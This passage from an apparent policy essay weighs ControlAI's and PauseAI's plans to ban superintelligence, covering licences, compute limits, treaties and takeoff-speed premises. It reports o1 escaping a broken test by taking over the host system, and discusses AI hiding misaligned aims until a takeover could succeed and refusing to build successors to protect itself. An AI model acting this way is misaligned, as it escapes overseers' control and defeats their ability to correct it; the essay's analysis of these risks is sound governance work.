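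The third prohibition is on AI that can break out of the environment its developer has assigned to it. Miotti compared such an AI to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes every other precaution useless. His example came from OpenAI's own tests of o1. The testers had given the model a broken computer security challenge that couldn't be solved as intended. The model gained control of the system that ran the challenge, started a new copy of the environment and solved the challenge there. It had escaped one layer of its confinement, though Miotti acknowledged that it never left the server. The incident shows that a model will go around a barrier to finish a task, but not that it was trying to get free. That behavior is worrying enough even without self-improvement.

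The brief extends this rule to bar AI systems from accessing outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the amount of access unsafe. The regulator could therefore restrict an assistant even if a customer had willingly given it an email account and a credit card. Miotti wants a rule because companies have mixed incentives. A runaway trading program could ruin a hedge fund, but the fund earns more in the meantime if the program has access to everything.

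The fourth prohibition is on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Miotti again argued that breaking this rule would make the others useless, because an improved system could get around limits designed for the old one. If AI systems improved each other "at machine speed", people couldn't follow what was happening, let alone correct it.

### The dispute over "found systems"

When ControlAI posted the plan on an online forum, a reader objected that the fourth prohibition protected against few threats that the rest of the plan didn't already cover. The reader also thought it would be either too unpopular for any government to adopt or, if ControlAI softened it, too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared.

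ControlAI replied that it had limited the rule to "found systems". These are systems like ChatGPT, which developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing line by line like ordinary software. The optimisation searches through possible settings for ones that give good results. The rule would apply only when found systems improve other found systems. People could still improve AI, and handwritten programs could still improve other handwritten programs. ControlAI said this limit made the policy much less burdensome because it covered only a very small subset of AI activities.

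The reader answered that the definition seemed to cover nearly all useful AI, and the reader is right. Developers set the weights of these models by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors, and this is what ControlAI means by optimisation. ControlAI's "very small subset" may be accurate as a share of everything people do with AI, but it includes the work that the leading companies care about most.

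The definition also doesn't specify how much help counts as an improvement. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that GPT-4 must not "considerably help" with the development of GPT-5, but that developers may use AI to record and transcribe a meeting about their next model. He would leave cases between these two to the courts, such as an OpenAI researcher using code written by a model to improve OpenAI's systems. By Miotti's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work in 2024, so the courts would have had to start with normal practice at the companies the law was meant for.

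ControlAI's plan doesn't cover Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. Better chips lead to better AI, but manufacturing a new chip takes months, so using AI to design chips can speed up progress without causing an intelligence explosion at the speed of software. The exception makes much more sense if ControlAI fears a fast takeoff in particular than if it wants to slow the acceleration of AI in general.

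The brief is less precise than ControlAI's forum reply to its critic, which limited the rule to found systems. The brief says AI should not improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". Because "particularly" implies that the rule also covers other systems, a court could apply it more widely than the reply described.

The reader's first objection, that the rule adds little, is harder to judge because how much this fourth prohibition adds depends on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Suppose a regulator approves a model in January. If AI systems rebuild the model every week, the safety case will be out of date by February because the approved model will no longer exist. If each new version takes a year, the regulator can ask for a new safety case every time, and the other three prohibitions provide most of the protection.

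### Licences and limits on computing power

ControlAI's brief would turn the institutes that governments set up to study AI safety into independent regulators. It proposes three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including ways to shut the system down | To catch dangerous models before and during training |
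| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are | To keep large amounts of computing power away from unregulated AI |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Compliance with the safety rules; automatic approval if the model becomes no more capable in any significant way | To catch dangerous changes after the regulator has approved a model |

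PauseAI uses the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but would forbid developers to cross it unless they can guarantee safety. ControlAI would require developers who want to cross it to apply for a licence and submit plans like those that companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It would also let a board of the regulator change the thresholds, so they wouldn't have to stay at GPT-4's level. But ControlAI's prohibition on unbounded AI might stop the same models anyway.

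The data-centre threshold is low. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips can do 10^17 operations a second at full speed, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips of the previous generation. The figure makes sense next to the training threshold. At a third of full speed, a data centre just below the line would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10^{17}} = 3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about nine and a half years, to reach 10^25 operations. Nobody without a licence could do an illegal training run of that size in one place within a useful time.

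Miotti also wants a fairly high cap on the total computing power of any data centre. The idea comes from nuclear inspections, where "breakout time" is how long a country would need to build a bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. If inspectors know how powerful a data centre is, they can work out how long an illegal training run would take there, and governments can set the cap so that they have time to respond. A limit on the size of training runs alone wouldn't give them enough time, because a company could keep a huge data centre for legal purposes and then use it to break the limit in a few days.

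A developer could shorten the nine and a half years in several ways. Doubling its chips with smuggled ones would cut the time to under five years. Ten data centres working together could finish in about one year if the connections between them did not slow training, and so could a single data centre with an algorithm that needed a tenth of the computation. Miotti argues that slow connections make training across many sites inefficient, and that governments could impose sanctions on countries that allowed it. The better algorithm is the hardest to stop because it requires no extra hardware that inspectors could count. Miotti relies on the other prohibitions and the test against remote workers to cover what the compute limits do not.

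### An inspectorate and a joint laboratory

Phase 1 begins with non-proliferation, which means preventing most people from getting the most dangerous AI systems. Miotti reasoned that, among eight billion people, some are terrorists and some want to hurt others, so every additional owner of a dangerous system adds to the risk. Non-proliferation would eventually rule out publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

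The host raised the worry that a system to control what everyone on Earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that governments already prevent people from building nuclear weapons in their backyards, and few people mind. He argued that if dangerous AI were in every home, governments could keep the world safe only by watching them all, so people who value privacy should want early controls on a few large data centres. This is a good argument for acting early, but only if some future AI will be too dangerous for ordinary people to own.

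An International AI Safety Commission would enforce the rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Its inspectors would track the world's computing power and check that each country enforced the prohibitions and licences. Countries would also monitor each other. The plan focuses on computing power because, as PauseAI also argues, chips and large data centres are easy to track. Researchers are developing chips that could report whether a training run has a valid licence, but Miotti didn't want governments to wait for these chips, since inspectors can visit a data centre in person.

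Miotti's precedents were the ban on biological weapons and the rapid worldwide rejection of human cloning. Miotti thought cloning would have been very valuable to countries, economically and militarily. That is hard to believe, and no company had invested tens of billions of dollars in it. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because powerful countries wanted them badly, but nine countries have them today. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, as Miotti believes, a treaty with nine exceptions would fail. If it would not, even an imperfect treaty could prevent a lot of harm.

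Miotti considered war the alternative to a treaty, because a country that couldn't persuade the others to stop would have to force them, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Miotti also rejected the idea that one country could use AI to take over the rest without a conflict. So although Miotti thinks a superintelligence could overpower everyone, the case for a treaty doesn't depend on any country being able to overpower the others.

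The second institution in Phase 1 is a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD would do more advanced AI research than governments allowed private companies to do, with security suited to military secrets. Once it had shown that a result was safe, it would share the benefits with the treaty countries.

ControlAI gives two reasons for GUARD. The first is that it would give countries a legal way to pursue their ambitions in AI, making them less tempted to build something dangerous alone. The second is that it would spread the gains from AI. Miotti expects whoever controls the AI that does most of the world's work to have enormous economic and military power, and wants to make sure no single country or company gets all of it. This concern applies even if the AI does exactly as it is told.

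The host asked whether Nigeria would really receive anything if it joined. An AI that can invent medicines can also invent diseases, so GUARD might decide that its best work was too dangerous to share. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem and suggested that GUARD could give some results only to governments. Nigeria would still depend on the judgment of a laboratory that larger countries would probably dominate. PauseAI objects that a central project would be a single point of failure. This objection also applies to GUARD, because ControlAI would concentrate the riskiest research in one place and trust the security and overseers there.

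### The red-team exercise of June 2025

In June 2025 Apart Research held an AI safety research hackathon on ControlAI's policies. One entry, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), examined the plan's six policies one at a time for loopholes and unintended consequences.

Vague definitions are one likely source of loopholes. In the forum dispute, even a sympathetic reader couldn't tell what "AIs improving AIs" covered. A company's lawyers would have more time and a stronger motive to find loopholes.

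Countries might also sign the treaty and then cheat. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating. If caught, it would lose GUARD benefits worth 6 and another 10 through sanctions. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 8, so the country gains by cheating. If inspections raise that chance to 80%, the expected loss is 12.8 and the country does better to comply. These figures are invented, but they suggest that better inspections could deter cheating as much as more generous benefits.

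They also leave out fear, the main incentive in ControlAI's argument. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens gains nothing by building it, whatever other governments do. Miotti relies heavily on governments believing this. If a government thinks the danger is small, or that it could control the system itself, only inspections, rewards and sanctions could keep it in the treaty.

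ControlAI prefers independent national regulators, but the Chinese Communist Party doesn't allow regulators much independence and would be unlikely to let one shut down a project that its leaders wanted. Other countries couldn't rely on the regulator's word, so foreign inspectors would have to check the data centres themselves.

### From the 2024 plan to the campaign of 2026

In 2025, ControlAI turned to a simpler strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which has only two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence. They then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from lawmakers to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. Countries would pass domestic laws first, and pressure for a treaty would build as more of them did so.

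The Direct Institutional Plan recommends four policies that a country can adopt immediately. The country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and require licenses for advanced AI development. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it won't use forbidden capabilities. The country would also ban dangerous capabilities and "precursors" of superintelligence, with automated AI research and hacking given as examples. The rule against AI improving AI remains as one example within this broader policy. The plan doesn't mention an intelligence explosion. ControlAI justifies the policies by saying that humanity would risk losing control of its future, and perhaps go extinct, if companies built superintelligence in the next few years.

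As evidence that the strategy works, ControlAI reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians supported its campaign within three months, over a third of those it had briefed. This is a high rate for a small group. It shows that politicians will endorse a warning and a call for binding rules, but endorsing these is much easier than voting for a licensing system that would cost companies money.

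Miotti's case has since moved further from self-improvement. In June 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) argued mainly that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, whereas people decide when to use a nuclear weapon. Miotti also argues that developers can't inspect those objectives well enough to correct them, citing an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. Miotti criticises AI companies for cutting people out of AI development, but presents this as a loss of human control and doesn't predict an intelligence explosion.

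The essay newly emphasizes a deadline that PauseAI also worries about. Miotti thinks better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. After that, even terrorists might be able to build a superintelligence. Ordinary technical progress by human engineers would be enough to make monitoring impossible, so this reason for hurry doesn't require a fast takeoff.

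In the essay, Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty, which they would defend against outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not mention GUARD or the 20-year period. He sets no end date, and says that no technical solution is in sight.

The definition of superintelligence has changed as well. In the regulator brief, an AI only had to surpass people in general tasks. In the Direct Institutional Plan, it had to be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In the June essay, it had to be vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower countries' national security institutions. Hardly anyone would object to banning an AI that fits the last description, but a regulator would struggle to recognise one before it existed. The definitions also cover different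 systems. An AI that outperformed people at all office work but could not defeat an army might break the rule in the brief, while a law based on the June essay would allow it. Like the definition on ControlAI's website, the June essay's definition already includes part of the second premise.

Much of Miotti's recent evidence comes from hacking. In the June essay, Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti uses the same model to argue that AI systems themselves are becoming threats, whereas before only the people using them were. The hacking shows that an AI can be a powerful weapon, which supports ControlAI's proposed ban on dangerous capabilities. It is weaker support for the claim that AI systems themselves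 are becoming threats, since a model can be very good at breaking into computers and still do it only when someone asks.

In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) discussed the companies' safeguards. OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. If the report is right, that is a good reason to have an outside regulator rate the models, whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

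A month later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that the world has already had at least one, and Miotti tells governments they still have time to act on it. In the most extreme accounts of a fast takeoff, by contrast, people get almost no warning.

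## Which demands still follow without the two premises

Most of PauseAI and ControlAI's case for a halt can be written as six premises and a conclusion, though neither campaign sets it out as a formal argument.

1. Companies will build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, unless governments stop them.
2. Once AI reaches roughly human level, recursive self-improvement will make it far superhuman within days to months.
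3. Developers will not have learned to align it by then.
4. The first superintelligence will have a decisive strategic advantage.
5. If it is misaligned, it will use that advantage to take control, and people will never get control back.
6. No company or country can prevent this by stopping alone, because the others will carry on.

The conclusion is that governments should stop all work towards superintelligence, in every country, before anything has visibly gone wrong, and should not let that work resume until developers know how to align a superintelligence.

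Sceptics of a sudden takeover reject premises 2 and 4. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) illustrates how much could depend on them. It presents the danger as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. Six conditions must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and the tree includes both a takeoff and a decisive advantage. Ruling out any one condition rules out the catastrophe described in the tree, but other catastrophes remain possible.

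### Removing the premises

Suppose first that self-improvement doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives an unusual reason to expect this. Salib, a law professor, accepts the usual arguments that alignment is hard and applies them to AI systems that might build their own successors. For example, an AI might get credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it copies this goal into a more capable successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, so it has reason to push its maker aside and take the steel they both need. An AI that could foresee this, and couldn't solve alignment, would do better not to build the successor. Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time at around human level, if the AI systems get to decide whether to self-improve.

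That last condition makes the argument less reassuring. Companies decide whether an AI works on its successor, and an AI that refused in order to protect itself would already be out of its developers' control. Salib himself points out that people could still build superintelligence without help from AI, and he wants regulators to redouble their efforts on other dangers, such as AI that hacks or deceives people and terrorists who use AI to make weapons.

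Dropping the assumption of a fast takeoff, for whatever reason, weakens the demand to act before anything has visibly gone wrong more than any other part of the conclusion. Developers would have years to study human-level systems, so premise 3 becomes less certain. A decisive strategic advantage also becomes less likely, because a lead of a few months matters little when capability grows slowly. Companies would still be trying to build superintelligence, and no company could prevent superintelligence by stopping alone.

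Some advocates of a halt already assume less than a fast takeoff. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide halt that might last decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants nobody to build superintelligence under present conditions. Their list of the assumptions readers are most likely to dispute includes AI going from around human level to superhuman "in less than a decade ...", which would still hold if it took nine years.

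If a fast takeoff happens but nobody gains a decisive advantage, several companies in several countries might all have superhuman systems by the end of the same summer, each strong enough to resist the others. A single rogue AI would no longer doom everyone, so the halt would not have to cover every country. Governments would still need to act quickly, because they would have only months to deal with new weapons, mass unemployment and rivals tempted to strike first. People could also lose control to all the systems together. Companies train their models in similar ways, and if those ways produce misaligned AI, having ten such systems instead of one would offer little protection.

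Even without the two premises, companies still want to build superintelligence, developers may not learn to align it in time, and competition prevents anyone from stopping alone. People could also gradually lose control to many misaligned systems, which is a slower version of premise 5. This is enough to justify limits on AI development and some coordination between countries, but not halting all AI development worldwide before the first sign of trouble.

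### The verdicts

| Demand | Campaign | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | ControlAI | Weakened | People could still lose control for good, but governments could adjust the line as they learn |
| No training above a fixed compute line unless safety is guaranteed | PauseAI | Weakened | Developers could go above the line in small, supervised steps |
| Acting before any warning | Both | Weakened | A slow passage leaves time to react, if governments have prepared |
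| 20-year term | ControlAI | Weakened | Institutions still need years, but governments could review the term |
| Treaty that every country signs | PauseAI, in 2024 | Weakened | An outsider could do great harm but couldn't doom everyone |
| Limits on publishing algorithms | PauseAI | Weakened | Ordinary research erodes compute limits, but a few illegal training runs would no longer be fatal |
| Limits on better hardware | PauseAI | Weakened | Same as for algorithms |
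| Safety case before training | ControlAI | Weakened | Developers could train a model first and make the case before release |
| Ban on AIs improving AIs | ControlAI | Dependent | Slower improvement leaves time to check each new version |
| A single world project for the most advanced AI | ControlAI | Dependent | A monopoly makes sense only if any one rival could doom everyone |
| Ban on breakout | ControlAI | Independent | An AI that escapes can do damage at its present level of ability |
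| Training, compute and application licences | ControlAI | Independent | Dangerous industries need licences at any speed of progress |
| Approval before deployment | PauseAI | Independent | Testing catches misuse and ordinary failures too |
| International inspectorate | Both | Independent | Countries need to check each other's compliance with any shared rule |
| Developer liability | PauseAI | Independent | It makes developers pay for harm they could have prevented |
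| Ban on training with copyrighted material | PauseAI | Independent | Copyright and inequality are sufficient reasons |
| Democratic control | PauseAI | Independent | AI that obeys its owner can still give the owner too much power |

The demands that don't depend on either premise are the most conventional ones. ControlAI describes part of its approach as "applying to AI the standards of high-risk industries", and those standards, such as requiring a licence to build aeroplanes, don't depend on whether a product can redesign itself. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI could become a legal person, makes the same point about licences, transparency rules and an international inspectorate, which it says "do not presuppose superintelligence". The paper expresses more doubt about prohibition, which may drive a technology underground or offshore.

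The case for liability rests on how AI companies behave today. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many of them reveal too little about their safety measures, tests and internal governance. As a result, outsiders can't check companies' safety claims or establish who should be liable when something goes wrong. This would be a problem even if AI models never improved.

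A demand that doesn't depend on the two premises can still contain details that do. ControlAI set its licensing threshold for data centres very low to prevent large secret training runs. A regulator who no longer thought one such run could be fatal might raise the threshold and spare many small operators the paperwork. ControlAI's ban on breakout has a similar problem because it would forbid systems that are *able* to escape. A model good enough to find security holes for defenders can probably find holes in its own container. If progress is slow, a regulator could let selected companies run such a model under tight security.

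### Bans on research

The blanket ban on AIs improving AIs depends on a fast takeoff, but it has a better defence than the fear of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do most of the research for ten generations of models, even at a year per generation, the people in charge may no longer understand why the latest model behaves as it does, which would be a form of gradual loss of control.

A narrower rule can deal with this danger. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) finds that rule too vague, since nobody has specified what meaningful approval involves. It recommends four minimum safeguards, which would apply once AI agents do or speed up a significant part of AI development. One requires developers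 to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained. AI could still do research under this safeguard, as long as people could understand the work.

The blanket ban would also be hard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement, or even loss of control. If the alternative were extinction within months, a ban that also stopped a lot of harmless work might be worth it. With years to respond, governments can ask developers to document what their AI systems contributed to each new model, and to stop if they can't explain those contributions.

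Limits on publishing algorithms look just as dependent at first, because PauseAI justified them by the danger of a sudden jump. But ordinary research also erodes limits on computation, as both campaigns have warned. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

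$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^{10}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20}$$

operations in ten years. A single Nvidia H100 chip can do that in about two days at full speed. After 20 years at the same rate, it would need about three seconds. The trend can hardly last that long, and it would probably slow down if the largest companies stopped training bigger models. Still, human researchers alone could wear away a compute limit well within ControlAI's 20 years.

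Scher and colleagues also estimate that the Transformer, PauseAI's example of a jump, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress at once.

The case for limiting algorithms is weaker without the premise of a decisive advantage. If one illegal training run could kill everyone, governments would have to keep dangerous methods from everyone, and censoring some research might be justified. Otherwise, they could accept that older capabilities will spread and use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing the software that a cheap hacking model would attack. Scher and colleagues, who support the restrictions, admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It is much harder to defend when it only delays a danger that people could survive.

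The single world project fails for a different reason: its monopoly is justified only if any rival project might doom the world. ControlAI wants the joint laboratory partly to spread the gains from AI, and that reason stands without either premise. But countries can share a laboratory without forbidding equally advanced work elsewhere, as they do with particle physics at CERN. If no project would otherwise get a decisive strategic advantage, giving one laboratory the best AI and holding everyone else back is likely to create such an advantage.

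### How much warning governments need

The demand to act before any warning depends on whether passing a law takes longer than the time between the first clear warning and irreversible harm. Suppose it takes 24 months to pass a law on dangerous AI. If the harm comes four months after the warning, a government that waits for the warning will be 20 months too late, so it needs to pass the law in advance. If the harm comes 60 months after the warning, the government can wait for the warning, pass the law and still have 36 months left.

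A slow takeoff doesn't make a reactive policy safe unless somebody has done the preparation beforehand. In its comments on a proposed US federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology expects a working oversight system to take several years to build. If hiring inspectors and developing tests takes 30 of those 36 months, the government has six months left. If politicians first spend a year arguing about whether the warning was real, the inspectors will start work six months after the harm has become irreversible.

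Barnett and Scher call this preparation an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. They argue that people who don't worry about misaligned AI should want it too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* adds that countries should start tracking AI hardware soon, because tracking will get harder the longer they wait.

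If inspectors are already at work and the law takes only six months to activate, a year of argument followed by activation would take 18 of the passage's 60 months. If the passage took four months, the law would still come too late. The case for preparing now therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but the case for halting now is weaker without one.

A case for acting early remains even if takeoff is slow, because waiting makes AI harder to control at any speed. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting training is enough only while nobody has trained a dangerous model. Once someone has, governments must also control who runs it, which requires far more intrusive inspections. Chips will also have spread to more places by then. Few sceptics are certain that takeoff will be slow, and someone who sees a 10% chance of the four-month transition accepts, by waiting, a 10% chance that any new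 rule will come too late.

A slow takeoff would weaken the case for ControlAI's 20-year term in much the same way. Miotti's reason for choosing 20 years would still hold, since a slow takeoff would not make scientists or governments work faster. But if researchers had learned by, say, the seventh year to align systems slightly stronger than the permitted ones, a government could safely raise the limit a little and see what happened. It could not safely do this if a fast takeoff were possible, because even a small increase might start one.

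Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They add that even if someone solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. These are good reasons to allow for a long pause, with a review every few years, but they don't require governments to fix its length at 20 years in advance.

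### How many countries have to join

Whether a treaty needs every country depends on how much damage the last few outsiders can do. In another example with invented numbers, 100 groups of developers each hold 1% of the world's computing power. A coalition persuades 90 of them to stop, so it controls 90% of that power, while the other ten carry on.

Suppose first that each of the ten has a 5% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence in the next decade, independently of the others, and that one such system would doom everyone. The chance of doom is then

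$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Without the coalition, the risk would have been over 99%, so the treaty helps, but the remaining risk is still too high to call safe. If nine of the ten outsiders also join, it falls to 5%. On average, each of these nine reduces the risk about six times as much as each of the first 90 did. A country that believes this should try very hard to bring in the last holdouts.

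Suppose instead that no group can doom everyone, and that the harm is proportional to the outsiders' share of computing power. If 100 groups would do 100 units of harm, the ten outsiders do 10. If nine of them join, the harm falls to 1. Each group that joins removes one unit, whether it joins first or last, so a coalition with 90% of the computing power prevents 90% of the harm that a perfect treaty would.

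The difference affects how far a coalition should go to enforce its rules. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a moratorium could have no exceptions for governments or militaries, and that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. That position is at least coherent if the AI in one data centre could kill everyone, but running the same risk to cut the harm from 10 units to 9 would be reckless.

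Time pressure also depends on how quickly a country that breaks an agreement could surge ahead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers how other countries could destroy that country's computing hardware, and warns that a delay of days could be fatal. The country might have millions of AI systems as good as human experts, and troops ready to defend its data centres. If surging ahead took years, sanctions and diplomacy would have a chance to work.

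Small outsiders could do more harm than the proportional example implies. A group with 1% of the world's computing power might use it to design a virus that kills millions of people, which would be far more than 1% of the harm from AI. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so 10% of a huge stock may be worse than half of a small one. Universal membership would therefore still be worth pursuing even if AI gave no one a decisive advantage, but a treaty could start with fewer members.

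Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Two years would not be enough to persuade other countries to join the pause if a takeoff could follow within weeks of that competitor catching up. If the competitor needed another five years to reach superintelligence, the United States and China would have seven years to persuade them.

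### The ban on superintelligence

ControlAI's central demand, a ban on superintelligence, is harder to judge than the details of its proposal. The main reason for the ban is that people might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence. A fast takeoff makes the ban look urgent, but that reason could be just as true if superintelligence took 15 years to arrive. If hospitals, power grids and armies came to depend on AI systems that no one could check, people might discover that the systems were misaligned only after it had become impossible to switch them off.

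More time helps only if people can use it, and competition may prevent them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, observes that AI has become the core business strategy of many of the world's largest companies, which invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it. Each further year of progress adds customers, shareholders and generals who would lose something if it stopped. A ban could therefore become harder to impose as the evidence for it grows, until the evidence is overwhelming but no government is willing to act on it. In that case, a ban could only happen early.

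People may also expect a slow takeoff because they expect governments to adopt the rules that a slow takeoff seems to make unnecessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published a proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want governments to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. They think policy has to produce a slow takeoff. Anyone who expects a slow takeoff because governments will intervene can't also use it as an argument against intervention.

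If AI progress would be slow even without a ban, opponents of a ban have a good reply. Developers would see weak systems deceive their users or break out of test environments, and could learn to prevent this before stronger systems did the same. Regulators could deal with one capability at a time, starting with help in making bioweapons and moving on to autonomous hacking once models became good at it. Partial rules also need less agreement than a ban, so they might come sooner. Scott Alexander argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on the ability to steer governments and companies.

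This reply assumes that people will act on the failures they see. A company in a close race may patch each problem just well enough to release the next model. If the patches hide the symptoms without fixing the cause, a decade of trial and error would correct very little. Partial rules work only if a regulator can make the company stop, so the licences matter a great deal if there is no ban.

### Whether the first attempt has to succeed

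Yudkowsky has an argument for a ban that would defeat this reply if it worked. In his TIME article he argued, much as Miotti later did, that humanity would get no second try at superhuman AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he granted that human scientists could solve the alignment problem if they had 100 years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterward. The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be safe as the real dictator of a country. Bob might behave well in the town because he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

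The supplement came up in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, where Yudkowsky complained that readers keep mistaking the argument for a claim about a sudden takeoff or a single winner. He insisted that developers must carry their lessons across the gap even if AI crosses it smoothly. A character in the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* agrees that the problem is fatal "whether it takes a day or a decade".

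Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't depend on AI improving quickly. Even if AI improves slowly, there could be a first day on which an attempt to take over would succeed, and no earlier test can fully reproduce the conditions on that day. But the argument does depend on a takeover being irreversible, and that requires a version of the decisive advantage. Many AI systems acting together could hold this advantage instead of one. If armies and other AI systems could always defeat a takeover, developers would survive the first attempt and learn from it. So the argument still applies for someone who doubts only that a single AI could overpower everyone, but not for someone who thinks no group of AI systems ever could.

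A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Speed matters to the last question because it affects how likely the first attempt is to fail. *The Problem*, MIRI's own summary of the case for a ban, combines speed with the first attempt when it says that researchers must solve many problems on the first critical try "with little time to iterate".

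In the dialogue, the pessimist supposes that two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 95% chance of handling each change correctly. If all 24 come at once, the chance that everything goes well is 0.95^24, or 29%. If they come one by one and the first 21 happen while people can still survive a failure, developers can fix their mistakes. Only the last three changes must then be handled correctly the first time, and the chance of success is 0.95^3, or 86%.

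Both figures assume that the changes are independent. The other character in the dialogue objects to this assumption because multiplying enough probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. To have a 90% chance of success over 24 independent changes, developers would have to be 99.6% sure of each one. The real odds are better than the product of the probabilities if one good method can handle several changes at once, and worse if one hidden flaw can defeat several methods at once.

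Yudkowsky commented under a review by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment. Barak doubts that there will be a single decisive test. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last, with failures that begin with leaks of private data and get steadily worse. To surprise everyone, a model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and then leave the takeover to a later generation of models. Barak thinks that if humanity fails, it will have had "many shots and missed them all".

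Other participants replied that an AI has good reason to behave well until it can win. Developers might catch a hundred clumsy attempts and improve their monitoring after each one, but they could test it only once against an AI that had a real chance of winning. Even if Barak is right that most failures will be visible, his critics may be right that the last one won't be.

A lot depends on the gap between the level of ability at which AI systems start to hide misaligned aims and the level at which they could take over. If they start hiding their aims well before they could take over, researchers can catch the systems that lie badly and learn which training methods make them honest. If they start well after, researchers will have years of help from very capable AI that isn't working against them. The first attempt to align AI that could take over will largely lack this evidence and help only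 if AI reaches both levels at nearly the same time. A fast takeoff would make that happen even if the levels were far apart.

A slow takeoff therefore weakens the case for banning superintelligence. Few governments would knowingly accept the 14% chance of permanent disaster in the more hopeful example, so they would still have reason to forbid the last step toward it. But they could allow developers to take some earlier steps, and decide where to stop with better evidence than is available now.

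## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A government needs evidence that the two premises are false before it relaxes its plans, whereas sceptics can drop them for the sake of argument. Most of the useful measurements date from 2026. They bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI is speeding up AI research, that the speed-up will feed on itself, and that the leading developer could use it to dominate everyone else. AI could double the pace of research once without increasing it further. Even if the pace kept rising, several rivals might advance together.

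### When self-improvement speeds up

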